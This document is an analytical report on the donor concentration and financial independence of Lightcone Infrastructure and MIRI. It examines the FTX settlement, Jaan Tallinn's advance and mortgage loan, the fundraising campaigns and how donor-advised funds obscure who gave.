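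Rose's comment only partly confirms Habryka's account, in which grantmakers were willing to fund Lightcone but their funder, Good Ventures, overruled them. It supports the part about Good Ventures but does not establish whether Lightcone would have received another large grant if Good Ventures had allowed it. Neither man was speaking for Good Ventures, so the reputational motive is Habryka's interpretation.

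Good Ventures made this choice, not Lightcone, which matters when judging Lightcone's independence. Lightcone has since had little to lose by displeasing Moskovitz, but it would have taken the money if it had been available.

The EA Infrastructure Fund is a smaller funder tied to effective altruism. As of November 2024, Lightcone had never applied to it, because Habryka helps manage a sister fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and saw a conflict of interest. Lightcone received a grant from the fund in 2025. Habryka does not expect another, because the fund is joining the Centre for Effective Altruism and he thinks its new leaders will worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

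### FTX and the settlement

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the managers of its estate sued to recover money it had given away. Their complaint listed payments to CFAR between March and October of that year. It alleged that the FTX Foundation had sent two payments of $500,000 to a title company as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, and had approved a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone on October 3.

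Habryka wrote that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for Lighthaven. The complaint described the two deposits as an intended loan that nobody seemed to have repaid, so it does not strictly contradict him.

Lightcone paid $1.7 million in a settlement, which Habryka described as around half of what FTX had given. That puts the original total at about $3.4 million. Legal fees came to another 15 percent of that total, or roughly $500,000. Lightcone therefore kept about $1.2 million, though CFAR's 2022 return would show about $3.4 million in gifts.

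### Tallinn's advance

Lightcone did not have $1.7 million to spare, so Tallinn and SFC, SFF's parent organization, provided it as a kind of advance on future donations. Tallinn now expects to pay only half of what SFF and similar processes recommend for Lightcone, until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million. The other $410,000 amounts to a gift. Habryka explained that Tallinn thought $1.29 million was fairer than the full amount.

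While the arrangement lasts, Tallinn pays half of each recommended grant and withholds the other half. Completing the arrangement will take $2.58 million in recommendations, of which Lightcone will receive $1.29 million in cash.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists a 2025 recommendation of $1,311,000 for Lightcone, including a $500,000 matching pledge and a $150,000 speculation grant that also seems to depend on matching. Habryka told donors that SFF would add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million they gave, or up to $325,000. At the 25 percent rate that SFF lists, $2.6 million in donations would bring in $650,000, which equals the pledge plus the speculation grant.

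| Part of the 2025 recommendation | Listed by SFF | Cash to Lightcone, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | $661,000 | $330,500 |
| Dependent on matching | $650,000 | $325,000 |
| Total | $1,311,000 | $655,500 |

The listed figure is therefore at least twice the new cash, and more than twice if the campaign raised less than $2.6 million. A full match would be 11 percent of the combined total from donors and SFF, compared with 20 percent at the listed rate.

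The withheld half still has value to Lightcone because it repays money Tallinn already provided. An analyst can either count the $1.7 million as a gift when Tallinn made it and count only cash in later years, or treat $1.29 million of it as a loan and count later recommendations in full. Counting both the $1.7 million and the full $1,311,000 would credit Tallinn twice for up to $655,500.

The advance may be nearly paid off. Habryka expected a fully successful campaign to bring Lightcone very close to receiving all of SFF's recommendations again. The 2025 round can account for only $655,500 of the $1.29 million, so Tallinn must have withheld most of the other $634,500 from earlier recommendations.

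Lightcone helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate grants, so each has relied on the other. About half of SFF's evaluators have typically had to recuse themselves from recommending money for Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Habryka believes this substantially lowers how much SFF gives Lightcone.

### The mortgage on Lighthaven

Tallinn is also Lightcone's main lender. Public property records list Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, as the lender on the hotel. In an answer to the LessWrong question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd and how are they related*, Habryka wrote that Tallinn owns the company and made the loan through it.

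According to the FTX estate's complaint, the loan was for $20 million, with $16.5 million for the purchase and $3.5 million for renovation and repairs. This is consistent with ProPublica's figures, which show that CFAR's liabilities rose by $20.2 million in 2022.

Lightcone pays about $1 million a year in interest on $20 million, a rate of 5 percent, which seems favorable. In late 2025 Habryka estimated that a mortgage on a neighboring building worth about $1 million would cost around $70,000 a year, or at least 7 percent. A difference of two percentage points would save Lightcone $400,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the loans differ in size and date, but it suggests that Tallinn gives Lightcone a sizable subsidy that does not appear in any list of donations.

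The interest also takes up much of what other people donate. Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including interest, and earned about $3.2 million, so donors covered a $400,000 gap. Without the interest, it would have had a $600,000 surplus. Donors also covered $1 million in interest left over from 2024. In effect, $1.4 million of the $3.1 million donated for Lightcone's work in 2025, or 45 percent, went to interest on Tallinn's loan.

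Lightcone paid Tallinn's company about $2 million that year, more than the most cash he could have given under the advance arrangement. Some of his donations come back to him, though he doesn't necessarily make money from Lightcone overall, since the interest is his return on $20 million he could have invested elsewhere. Lightcone used money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund to make the late 2024 payment.

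A donor's main power over a charity is to stop giving, but a mortgage lender may be able to take the charity's property if it misses a payment. The deed on Lighthaven also assigns the property's rents to Slimrock, which typically lets a lender collect them after a default.

In early November 2024, Lightcone had a $1 million interest payment due and only about $200,000 in the bank. It negotiated a delay with Tallinn until March 2025. If he had refused, Lightcone would have had to find the money within days, probably by borrowing against the building next door, or default on the loan that pays for its campus. The delay was worth as much to Lightcone at that moment as a $1 million gift, but the largest-donor share does not include it.

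The loan also limits how much Lightcone would keep if it sold the campus. Habryka has used the $20 million owed as a rough estimate of what the renovated property is worth. If that estimate is right, a sale would repay Tallinn and leave little to keep LessWrong running.

There is no sign that Tallinn has used this power to influence Lightcone's work. He paid for the settlement, agreed to delay the interest and kept funding Lightcone after two other large funders left. Foreclosure would give him an unusual, hard-to-value property and damage organizations he supports. Still, Lightcone's leaders have strong reasons to stay on good terms with him, and those reasons would remain even if he stopped donating.

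### The largest-donor share by year

The sources support only wide ranges. For 2023, the table gives the share of the largest donor, whoever that was. For the other years, it gives the share of the largest funder whose giving can be estimated from the sources, and someone else may have given more.

| Year | Funder | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX | 22% to 43% |
| 2023 | Unknown | 12% to 75% |
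| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, with SFC | 12% to 52% |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | 11% to 42% |

In 2022, FTX's $3.4 million was 43 percent of an $8 million budget, or 30 percent of everything CFAR received. Treating the two $500,000 deposits as loans lowers FTX's share of CFAR's receipts to 22 percent. Habryka's rough estimate of a third is in the middle of this range. If three funders each supplied a third, the concentration index was about 0.33, or three effective donors.

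In 2023 Buterin and McCaleb each gave $1 million, or 12 percent of CFAR's contributions, so the largest donor gave at least that share. Habryka also named two donors who gave $150,000 between them. The upper limit on the largest donor's share assumes that all of CFAR's contributions were for Lightcone and that one other donor gave everything these four did not.

The range for 2024 depends mostly on how much of the settlement money, which probably arrived that year, counts as a gift. If all $1.7 million counts and is added to the $1.57 million on Lightcone's own return, it makes up 52 percent of the total. If only the $410,000 that Tallinn will not withhold later counts, and Lightcone raised another $3 million through the two charities, the share is 12 percent. Any SFF grants that year would raise both figures.

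The 2025 percentages are shares of the $3.1 million donated for Lightcone's own work. The low figure counts only the $330,500 in unconditional cash from SFF's 2025 round. The high figure, 42 percent, assumes that Tallinn has paid the most the advance allows since the settlement, $1.29 million, and that all of it arrived in 2025. Dividing SFF's listed $1,311,000 by $3.1 million also gives 42 percent, but that is the top of the range, not the best estimate. If Lightcone received exactly the $655,500 from the 2025 round, Tallinn's share was 21 percent.

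Lightcone's 2025 return will probably make Tallinn look more dominant than that, because it should include the sponsored projects. SFF had awarded four of them $590,000 in speculation grants before the round ended, and Tallinn could have supplied nearly all of the $1 million the projects received. Counting that money in both his giving and the total, his share of the roughly $4.1 million in contributions would be between 22 and 56 percent.

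## Lightcone's fundraisers and the number of its donors

After losing two of its three largest funders, Lightcone sought donations from LessWrong readers and people who attend events at Lighthaven. It has run two large public campaigns, in the winters of 2024–25 and 2025–26. The first drew about 600 donors, more than MIRI has reported for any of its campaigns. The size of the largest gifts is uncertain in both.

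### The two campaigns

Lightcone Infrastructure sought $3 million in the first campaign, an unusually large sum because it had to make two interest payments on Lighthaven within 12 months. When the campaign closed in January 2025, Lightcone had raised over $2.1 million and expected another $100,000 to $200,000. That was short of the goal but above $2 million. Lightcone thought that if it raised less than $2 million, it would probably have to close or make very deep cuts.

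*Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025) opened the second campaign on December 13, 2025. Lightcone needed about $2 million to continue as before in 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven.

The donor count for the first campaign comes from a comment by Habryka on Lightcone Infrastructure's second appeal. A reader had written that the title seemed to address people who had grown rich from bitcoin, not someone who might give $20. Habryka replied that Lightcone does largely rely on substantial private donations, and that the year before it had "like 600 donors" and an average donation of $3,000. These figures are rough, since $2.1 million divided by 600 is $3,500, but 600 is well above the roughly 350 donors that MIRI counted in December 2025.

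Unlike the first appeal, the second has no closing update, so the best evidence of its result is a page on the donation platform every.org. By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure had raised $1,458,355 there from 69 supporters. This total exceeds the $1.4 million minimum, even without counting gifts made in other ways.

SFF's match of 12.5 cents per dollar would bring the every.org total to about $1.64 million. Lightcone would have needed about $320,000 more in donations made outside every.org, plus the match on that amount, to reach $2 million.

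### What each public record measures

Lightcone showed its fundraising progress on a meter on the LessWrong front page. In the first campaign, the meter included donations from any source, so a grant from an institution would have counted. In the second, the meter included SFF's matching money, so a reading of $2 million would have meant about $1.78 million from donors and $220,000 from SFF.

The meter's first mark in the second campaign was at $1 million, and at least two readers thought this was the amount Lightcone needed to survive. Habryka said he didn't put a mark at $1.4 million because reaching it would still mean major cuts, and he thought people would focus on it too much.

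Donors choose whether to appear on LessWrong's donor leaderboard and under what name, so it may not reveal who they are. Lightcone offered a place to anyone who gave at least $5,000 in the first campaign and at least $1,000 in the second, so a longer list in the second would not necessarily mean more large donors.

Lightcone also recognizes donors by putting their names on parts of its campus. In the second campaign, it offered a plaque for gifts above $2,000 and a named structure, such as a meeting room or gazebo, for gifts above $20,000. Donors who gave still more could have a whole lecture hall or area named after them. A donor known as Drethelin opened the first campaign with $150,000, and Lightcone named its northwest gardens after them for at least two years. Counting the named structures would give a rough minimum for the number of people who have ever given $20,000, but it wouldn't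 show how many still give, because the names stay up whether or not the donors give again.

### Why 69 supporters is not a donor count

The every.org page suggests an average gift of about $21,000, six or seven times the average in the first campaign. Part of the difference probably comes from donors who gave in other ways:

- During the first campaign, Lightcone recommended every.org for cash gifts under $5,000 and offered bank transfers to larger donors, who would lose less to fees.
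- During the second, it recommended every.org for cash, stock and cryptocurrency, but invited people to arrange large cryptocurrency gifts directly. It made the same offer to donors who did not want every.org to know who they were.
- Some British donors use an intermediary charity to get tax relief. One reported giving £5,000 this way in each campaign.
- At least one donor seems to have used an old card-payment link, to Habryka's surprise.
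- Lightcone Infrastructure has raised $82,005 on Manifund.

The page's dates also do not match the campaign's exactly. Lightcone Infrastructure's every.org page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, was already open while Habryka was writing the December appeal. It was still open the following summer, though it gained only $1,200 between June and August.

An average of $21,000 is also a poor guide to what the typical donor gave. In the comments on the second appeal, people reported 12 completed gifts with specific amounts, totaling about $152,000. The mean is almost $13,000, but the median is about $2,750, and the two largest gifts make up 82 percent of the money. People who announce their gifts are not a random sample, and those who gave $20 may have seen no reason to mention it, so the true median could easily be lower.

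Two of the 12 gifts were donation swaps. For example, someone in Germany could not deduct a gift to Lightcone, so they gave $3,000 to a charity another person wanted to support, and that person gave $3,000 to Lightcone. Swaps don't change the number of donors, but the donor on record is not the person who wanted Lightcone to have the money.

Lightcone does not seem to be trying to get as many donors as possible. When a commenter with a recent medical bill and worries about savings asked how much to give, Habryka suggested a symbolic amount and told them to build up their finances first. The EA Forum post *my 2025 donations so far*, whose author gave Lightcone $100,000, discourages people from donating unless they have a few million dollars in assets.

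### The largest donor's share

The largest gift publicly tied to the first campaign is Drethelin's $150,000. The largest tied to the second is $100,000 from a married couple, who recalled giving $50,000 the year before. The table shows what these gifts imply, excluding SFF's match.

| | Winter 2024–25 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from donors | $2.1 million to $2.3 million | At least $1.46 million |
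| Donor count | About 600 | At least 69 |
| Largest reported gift | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Lowest possible largest-donor share | 7% | 3% |
| Highest possible largest-donor share | About 90% | About 92% |

The couple's share was 3 percent if the second campaign reached its $3 million goal, and 7 percent if donors gave only what every.org recorded. The upper limits apply if one unidentified donor gave nearly everything apart from the largest reported gifts.

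For the first campaign, the true figure is probably much closer to the bottom of the range. If one person had given 90 percent of the money, the other 600 or so would have averaged only about $330, including Drethelin's $150,000. The $3,000 average would then have been a very misleading answer to a question about small donors. A year later, Lightcone was still using the Drethelin Gardens as its example of what a donor could get for a very large gift. This is weaker evidence, since a larger donor may have wanted to stay anonymous. Habryka also said that Lightcone received "a bunch of private company equity" in that campaign, but not what it was worth or how many people gave it.

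If Drethelin was the largest donor, the first campaign was far less concentrated than anything in MIRI's recent records. The concentration index cannot exceed the largest donor's share, because each donor's squared share is at most their own share multiplied by the largest one. With a largest share of 7 percent, the index is at most 0.07, which means at least 14 effective donors. If the other 599 donors had all given the same amount, there would be about 150 effective donors, but that is unrealistic given the reported gifts of about $50,000.

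The second campaign is harder to judge. If 68 of the 69 supporters on every.org gave $3,000 on average, as donors had the year before, the other one gave about $1.25 million, or 86 percent of the page's total. But 13 gifts of $100,000 and 56 of about $3,000 would produce nearly the same total, with no donor giving more than 7 percent of it. The high average makes a very large gift more likely than in the first campaign, but it does not show that there was one.

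With the match included, Jaan Tallinn, the funder of SFF's pledge, is the largest contributor whose amount can be estimated, at up to 11 percent of the combined total. The match on the every.org donations alone is about $182,000, nearly twice the couple's gift.

Donors who give this much may also stop giving. One commenter had given $100,000 the previous year but decided not to give again, partly because they had little enthusiasm for most of Lightcone's projects. This may be the gift that *my 2025 donations so far* describes. SFF matched that gift, but the donor had not known it would, so they may have given between the two campaigns. Losing $100,000 is a setback for Lightcone, since it is 5 percent of the $2 million it needs in a year, but the couple who doubled their gift made up about half of the loss.

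### Is Lightcone funded mainly by private individuals?

The December 2025 appeal exists in two versions. An undated copy describes Lightcone as "mostly funded by donations from private individuals". In a copy from March 15, 2026, Habryka wrote instead that "we rely on donations from private individuals to keep things going".

The March wording is easier to defend because Lightcone can rely on individuals even if they give less than half the money. If nobody else had given, SFF's 2025 round would have brought Lightcone only $330,500 in cash, less than a quarter of the $1.4 million it needed to survive.

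Whether individuals gave most of the money depends partly on how to count Tallinn, a private individual who gives through SFF. In its appeal, Lightcone describes SFF as the only large philanthropic foundation able to fund it, and contrasts such funders with the "non-institutional donors" who have to fill the gap. On that reading, SFF is an institution and Tallinn's money does not count as giving by individuals.

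The claim probably holds for 2025 even without counting Tallinn. Donors gave about $3.1 million for Lightcone's own work that year, so for the claim to hold, the other individuals must have given more than $1.55 million. The main unknown is the size of the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant. Assuming no other institution gave, the table shows how large that grant would have to be to make the claim false under the low, middle and high estimates of Tallinn's giving.

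| Tallinn's giving in 2025 | His share | Everyone else | Claim is false if the fund gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330,500 | 11% | $2.77 million | $1.22 million |
| $655,500 | 21% | $2.44 million | $0.89 million |
| $1,290,000 | 42% | $1.81 million | $0.26 million |

Only the last row, the unlikely top of the range for Tallinn's giving, leaves much doubt.

The share of Lightcone's funding that came from private individuals also depends on whether it is measured against donations or total income. Lighthaven's revenue of about $3.2 million in 2025 was slightly more than all donations combined, so private individuals cannot have supplied most of Lightcone's total income.

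If Tallinn counts as a private individual, the claim is almost certainly true, but it is much weaker evidence of Lightcone's independence, because it groups a person who may have given over $1 million with someone who gave $200. The same problem arises without Tallinn, since Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023, are also private individuals. A charity could get all its money from private individuals and still depend on two of them. The 600 donors and the fairly modest size of the largest known gifts are better evidence that Lightcone has broad support.

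### Donors who might leave together

A charity with many donors may be less independent than it looks if many of them belong to the same social group. In the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's second appeal, a reader asked whether newly rich employees of the AI company Anthropic might soon cover most of Lightcone's costs. Habryka replied that he did not want employees of the leading AI companies to supply more than half of its funding, then lowered his guess at the right limit to 40 percent.

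Another commenter thought this was too cautious. They argued that twenty or more employees with varied opinions would be much less likely than Open Philanthropy to withdraw their money all at once or to pressure Lightcone. Habryka agreed that depending on such a group would be better than depending entirely on Open Philanthropy, and said he "pretty intensely" regretted having relied on it so much. But he thought that beliefs within a social group tend to be closely correlated, and that if Lightcone depended on these employees, it would face implicit pressure not to disagree with them, because they could coordinate to stop giving. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent.

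The usual measures would miss this risk. If 20 employees each gave 2 percent of Lightcone's donations, they would add only 0.008 to the concentration index. But if they all made the same decision about whether to keep giving, treating them as one donor with a 40 percent share would be more accurate. That would add 0.16 to the index and leave Lightcone with at most about six effective donors.

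## How anonymous and donor-advised gifts limit a verdict on independence

Every measure of donor concentration assumes the analyst can tell which gifts came from the same person, which is only partly possible for MIRI and Lightcone. MIRI received $16.3 million from its December 2025 campaign and the two large gifts that followed, including $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Dustin Moskovitz gave 61 percent of the total, or 79 percent if he is also the anonymous donor.

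### Who knows the donor's name?

Some donors are anonymous only to the public. The donor who gave the $2.9 million approached MIRI in January 2026, and MIRI thanks this donor separately from Moskovitz, so its staff presumably know who it is. MIRI also recognized the anonymous cryptocurrency investor who donated in 2021 as someone who had given before.

Other donors are unknown even to the charity. Someone can mail cash or send cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody has linked to a name. The charity then cannot tell whether two such gifts came from one person.

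The sponsor of a donor-advised fund knows who recommended each grant and may or may not tell the charity. MIRI could therefore know who recommended one grant from a sponsor but not who recommended the next. Some of the $1.8 million from its December campaign came through donor-advised funds, but MIRI does not say how much.

### One gift and three tax returns

Suppose the founder of a software company puts $3 million into a donor-advised fund in 2024 and deducts the gift that year. The deduction requires a written statement that the sponsor has exclusive legal control of the money, according to IRS Notice 2017-73, *Request for Comments on Application of Excise Taxes* (2017). In 2026 the founder recommends a $2.9 million grant to MIRI. The sponsor agrees and sends the money, and the founder gets no second deduction.

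| Party | What its return tells the IRS | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A gift to the sponsor in 2024 | Nothing |
| Sponsor | Possibly the founder's name (Schedule B), and a grant to MIRI in 2026 (Schedule I) | The grant to MIRI, without the founder's name |
| MIRI | A grant from the sponsor in 2026 (Schedule B) | A larger total for contributions |

None of the three returns connects the founder to MIRI. Even the IRS may not find the founder on the sponsor's Schedule B, because the schedule's 2 percent rule would let a publicly supported sponsor that took in over $150 million in 2024 leave out a $3 million donor.

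The sponsor may still identify the founder to MIRI in the letter that comes with the money. In an IRS example, a charity receives such a letter and then publicly thanks the person who recommended the grant. But the letter is private, and a founder can usually ask the sponsor to leave the name out.

Matching amounts across tax returns seldom identifies the donor behind a donor-advised grant. The founder's gift and the sponsor's grant differ in size and are two years apart, and federal law sets no deadline for a donor-advised fund to pay out. A sponsor also reports only one total for each charity it supports, so the $2.9 million listed for MIRI could have come from one account or from forty.

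If the founder's money reached the donor-advised fund through a family foundation, the foundation's public return would name the fund's sponsor as the recipient, not MIRI. Many foundations use donor-advised funds, for example to simplify their grantmaking, according to the Council on Foundations' *Recommendations for 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan Notice 2026-23* (2026). The Council asks Treasury to let foundations count transfers to these funds toward their required payouts if they recommend grants from the money within five years. Anyone who searches Good Ventures' returns for its share of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI could have the same problem.

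### Why the gift can count in full as public support

The 2 percent cap in Schedule A does not apply to a grant from a publicly supported sponsor unless the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient. The founder only gave advice that the sponsor could have rejected, so the law ordinarily treats the $2.9 million as the sponsor's own gift, and MIRI can count all of it as public support. A similar rule applies to charities like Lightcone that file under Part III of the schedule.

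The distinction between advice and earmarking is much less useful for measuring dependence than it is in property law. The founder cannot legally get the money back or force the sponsor to spend it, but if the founder lost interest in MIRI, the sponsor would have no reason to send another grant.

In Notice 2017-73, the IRS acknowledged that some donors and charities were using sponsors as intermediaries to get around the cap. It said it was considering three changes to the public support calculation:

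- A charity would treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from whoever had put money into the fund.
- It would treat all anonymous contributions as coming from one person, including grants for which the sponsor did not identify the donor.
- It could count a sponsor's grant in full only if the sponsor stated that the money did not come from a donor-advised fund or that no donor had advised the grant.

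The first change could have had a large effect on MIRI. Good Ventures supplied $6.24 million of the 2020 grant. If all of that reached MIRI through a donor-advised fund, and none of it is already in the excess on line 5, the change would remove $5.88 million from the public support on MIRI's 2024 return. Public support would fall from 66.1% to 33.6%, barely above the one third that MIRI needs.

The second change is cruder. Suppose 50 unrelated people each supply 2 percent of a charity's support through donor-advised funds. The charity's public support percentage would be 100 if the sponsors named the donors and 2 if they did not. Charities would therefore have a strong reason to ask for the names, but the public would not receive them.

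The changes would probably not affect some pooled money. The Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule* explains that, under rules Treasury proposed in 2023, a fund with many donors is not a donor-advised fund if none of them can expect to advise on its grants. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund choose its grants, so its money would probably still count in full.

### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

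The IRS has not adopted any of the three changes. Charities and donors may rely on only one part of the notice. That part lets a donor-advised fund pay a charity that its donor has made a pledge to, if the sponsor does not mention the pledge.

Public support first joined the yearly list of tax guidance projects in November 2022, according to JD Supra. The 2023 proposed rules left it for a later release, Mondaq reported. It was still on the 2024–2025 priority list but not on the 2025–2026 one. Kies and Bessent (2025), in *2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan*, explained that they had left out some projects that did not fit the year's priorities, which included the new tax law and deregulation, and that some might return. EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan includes various projects* (2025) noted that three of the four projects on donor-advised funds were gone and that it was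 unclear whether work on them would continue.

The latest list came out on September 29, 2026. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) picks out the projects most relevant to charities, and none concerns the public support calculation. Foundations also show little sign of pressing to revive the rules on that calculation. In May 2026, the Council on Foundations asked for two other sets of rules on donor-advised funds but did not mention these.

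Two projects on the new list could still help outsiders. One covers "certain donor advised fund arrangements" and the other what charities must report about fiscal sponsorship. Both cite section 6033 of the tax code, the legal basis for Form 990. Better reporting of fiscal sponsorship would make it easier to separate Lightcone's own donations from the roughly $1 million it received for other people's projects in 2025.

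### How far hidden gifts can change the figures

Anonymous gifts can make donations look less concentrated than they are, because an analyst may count several gifts from one person as coming from several people, or may miss that a named donor also gave anonymously.

Let a be the share from the largest named donor and h the combined share of all hidden gifts. The largest-donor share is at least a (or the largest hidden gift, if that is bigger) and at most a + h. Merging two donors with shares x and y also raises the concentration index by 2xy, because

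(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

The damage is therefore greatest when both gifts are large. The table applies this to MIRI's $16.3 million. The index values are ranges because the sizes of the campaign gifts are unknown.

| Who gave the $2.9 million | Largest-donor share | Concentration index | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 61% | 0.42 to 0.43 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 61% | 0.45 to 0.46 | About 2.2 |
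| Dustin Moskovitz | 79% | 0.64 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 1.6 |

The 61 percent figure is much more likely. MIRI describes an offer from one donor and, shortly afterward, a gift from Moskovitz, and thanks both. If Moskovitz had made both gifts, he would have hidden the smaller one while letting MIRI announce the larger, and MIRI's account would be seriously misleading.

A relative is harder to rule out as the donor. If Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, had given the $2.9 million, MIRI could truthfully describe two donors, but Schedule A would count the couple as one. There is no evidence that she did. Outsiders cannot rule out the 79 percent figure, but it is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

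MIRI's 2026 tax return may not show whether the two gifts came from one person or two. If both came directly from individuals, line 5 of Schedule A would be about $450,000 higher for one donor than for two, because each donor gets only one 2 percent allowance. But a change in any other large donor's giving could produce the same difference.

The anonymous donor of the $2.9 million could also be the cryptocurrency investor who gave MIRI about $17 million by 2021. That would raise the investor's lifetime total to about $20 million, still less than the $25.9 million that Moskovitz and Tuna have given or directed. If the couple gave the $2.9 million, their total would be $28.8 million, so they remain MIRI's largest source of money in either case.

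For Lightcone, the more serious risk is counting one person as several donors. If the money on its every.org page came from 13 gifts of $100,000 and 56 small ones, the largest donor's share could be as low as 7 percent. But if one person had made five of the large gifts from different accounts, that person's share would be 34 percent.

### Who counts as an effective altruist?

Critics who say that effective altruists pay for MIRI and Lightcone need a way to decide who is one. The movement has no membership list, and four tests seem reasonable:

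- Self-description: does the donor use the label?
- Advisers: do people in the movement choose the grants?
- Institution: does the money come through one of the movement's organizations?
- Origin of the money: did the donor earn it in order to give it away, or through a business tied to the movement?

The tests can give different results. Self-description may miss people who dropped the label after FTX collapsed but still fund the same things. The institution test may count too much, because an organization in the movement can pass on money from people who have never used the label.

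| Test | Moskovitz | Tallinn | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Yes | Open | Open |
| Advisers | Yes for the 2020 grant, unknown for 2026 | Mixed | Unknown |
| Institution | Yes for the 2020 grant, unknown for 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | None, he gave directly |
| Origin of the money | Facebook | Skype | Ethereum |

Moskovitz is the donor most clearly tied to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner reported that he has publicly identified with the movement, and the committee that set the size of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant existed to support it. His $10 million gift is harder to classify because MIRI names no adviser or institution behind it. It counts as effective altruist money mainly because of how he has described himself.

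David Sacks and other critics group Tallinn and Buterin with the movement, but that doesn't show that either man describes himself as part of it. The table leaves that question open for both.

Tallinn relied on 12 evaluators in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), three of whom stayed anonymous. The three members of its Freedom Track accounted for 97 percent of the money recommended for MIRI, and SFF names two of them, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz. The Main Track accounted for 95 percent of Lightcone's recommendation, and its six members included MIRI's chief executive and its president. So Lightcone's largest known funder took advice on the round from two of MIRI's leaders, a tie between the organizations that a list of donors would not show. The published totals do not show how each evaluator rated Lightcone.

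Tallinn's other grants suggest that his giving overlaps with effective altruism but that he isn't a member of the movement. The same round's recommendations included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, or 0.3 percent of the $34.3 million total. They also included $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

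We can infer little about who advised Buterin from the fact that he gave to MIRI directly. Whether he counts as an effective altruist donor affects the effective altruist share of MIRI's funding in earlier years, but not in recent years unless he is the anonymous donor. From 2016 to 2021, Open Philanthropy supplied 29 percent of MIRI's contributions. Adding Buterin raises the effective altruist share to 39 percent, and adding the anonymous cryptocurrency investor raises it to 72 percent.

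None of the three made his fortune through effective altruism. FTX's money would come closest to passing the origin test, because Sam Bankman-Fried said he went into finance to earn money for the movement's causes. By that test, Lightcone's largest known link to effective altruism would be FTX, which went bankrupt in 2022.

### The effective altruist share of MIRI's recent money

The share depends on how many of these donors count. Each row of the table adds another group to the one above it.

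| Money counted as effective altruist | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only gifts known to have come from an effective altruist institution | $0 | 0% |
| Moskovitz's gift | $10.0 million | 61% |
| The SFF match, funded by Tallinn | $11.6 million | 71% |
| The anonymous gift | $14.5 million | 89% |
| Every gift to the December campaign | $16.3 million | 100% |

Zero is too strict, because donors could then lose the label just by paying from a different account. The top figure is also unrealistic, because at least some of MIRI's campaign donors probably support it for their own reasons. The most useful range is 61 to 89 percent.

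Even the low end is a majority, but it consists entirely of Moskovitz's gift, so it falls to zero if he no longer considers himself an effective altruist. The figure is therefore better evidence that MIRI relied on Moskovitz than that it relied on the effective altruism movement.

His record also makes it hard to treat effective altruist money as a single bloc. Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with Tuna, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Moskovitz then gave $10 million to MIRI, even though it works on the same problem, belongs to the same community and has a reputation for more extreme views.

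The share of Lightcone's funding that comes from effective altruists is even less certain. Of the $3.1 million donated for its own work in 2025, the only institutional money clearly tied to the movement is a grant of unknown size from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Counting Tallinn would add 11 to 42 percent. Many of Lightcone's individual donors may also be effective altruists, since Lightcone's community overlaps with theirs, but nobody has published a survey of these donors.

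### Does a large share mean dependence?

Even if outsiders knew exactly who gave what, they could disagree about whether MIRI depends on Moskovitz.

People who worry about a large share can point out that a donor can have influence without attaching conditions. A charity that has received $10 million and hopes for another $10 million has a reason to avoid offending the donor. Its leaders may drop a project or soften a statement without being asked, and no audit would record that. The donor may also stop giving for reasons the charity cannot control, as Open Philanthropy did with Lightcone.

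Another advantage of the share is that outsiders can estimate it. Almost every charity would say it is willing to lose a funder, but that claim is hard to check until the funder threatens to leave.

The opposing view is that a charity's alternatives matter more than the source of its last gift. Moskovitz cannot take back what he has given. MIRI announced no conditions on how or when it spends the money, which gives it more freedom than a grant paid in yearly installments would. Without him, MIRI would still have had about two years of reserves. MIRI says the campaign and the two later gifts roughly tripled its reserves. The audited figures suggest an increase closer to two and a half times, though MIRI may define reserves more narrowly than net assets.

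One calculation takes both views into account. Let R be the charity's reserves, S its yearly spending and O its yearly income from everyone except the largest donor. If that donor gives nothing more, the reserves will last

R / (S − O) years

MIRI has roughly $26.5 million in reserves with all the new gifts and expected to spend $8 million in 2026. If its other donors and SFF match their December campaign total of $3.4 million every year, MIRI could continue for 5.8 years without more money from Moskovitz. If it raised its spending to $12 million a year, it could continue for only 3.1 years. MIRI says the money will make it more confident about hiring, so the gift could make it more dependent in the future even though it makes it less dependent now.

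Lightcone's position is weaker than MIRI's, although its largest known donor gave a much smaller share. Tallinn probably supplied about 21 percent of the donations for Lightcone's own work in 2025, a third of Moskovitz's share at MIRI. But Lightcone needs about $2 million a year from donors, and the new charity had only $759,367 in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for less than five months. Habryka expected to shut down if donations fell below $1.4 million, and the donations on every.org were just above that. If Tallinn had withdrawn his grants, Lightcone might have survived the year with major cuts, but it might not have survived if he had also refused to be flexible about the loan on Lighthaven.

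Ranking the two organizations by largest-donor share alone would therefore make MIRI look more dependent, even though Lightcone would run out of money sooner.

It is harder to judge whether either charity is willing to lose a funder. MIRI gave up most of its technical research for public campaigning without knowing which past funders would keep supporting it. That is evidence of independence, though MIRI had ample reserves at the time.

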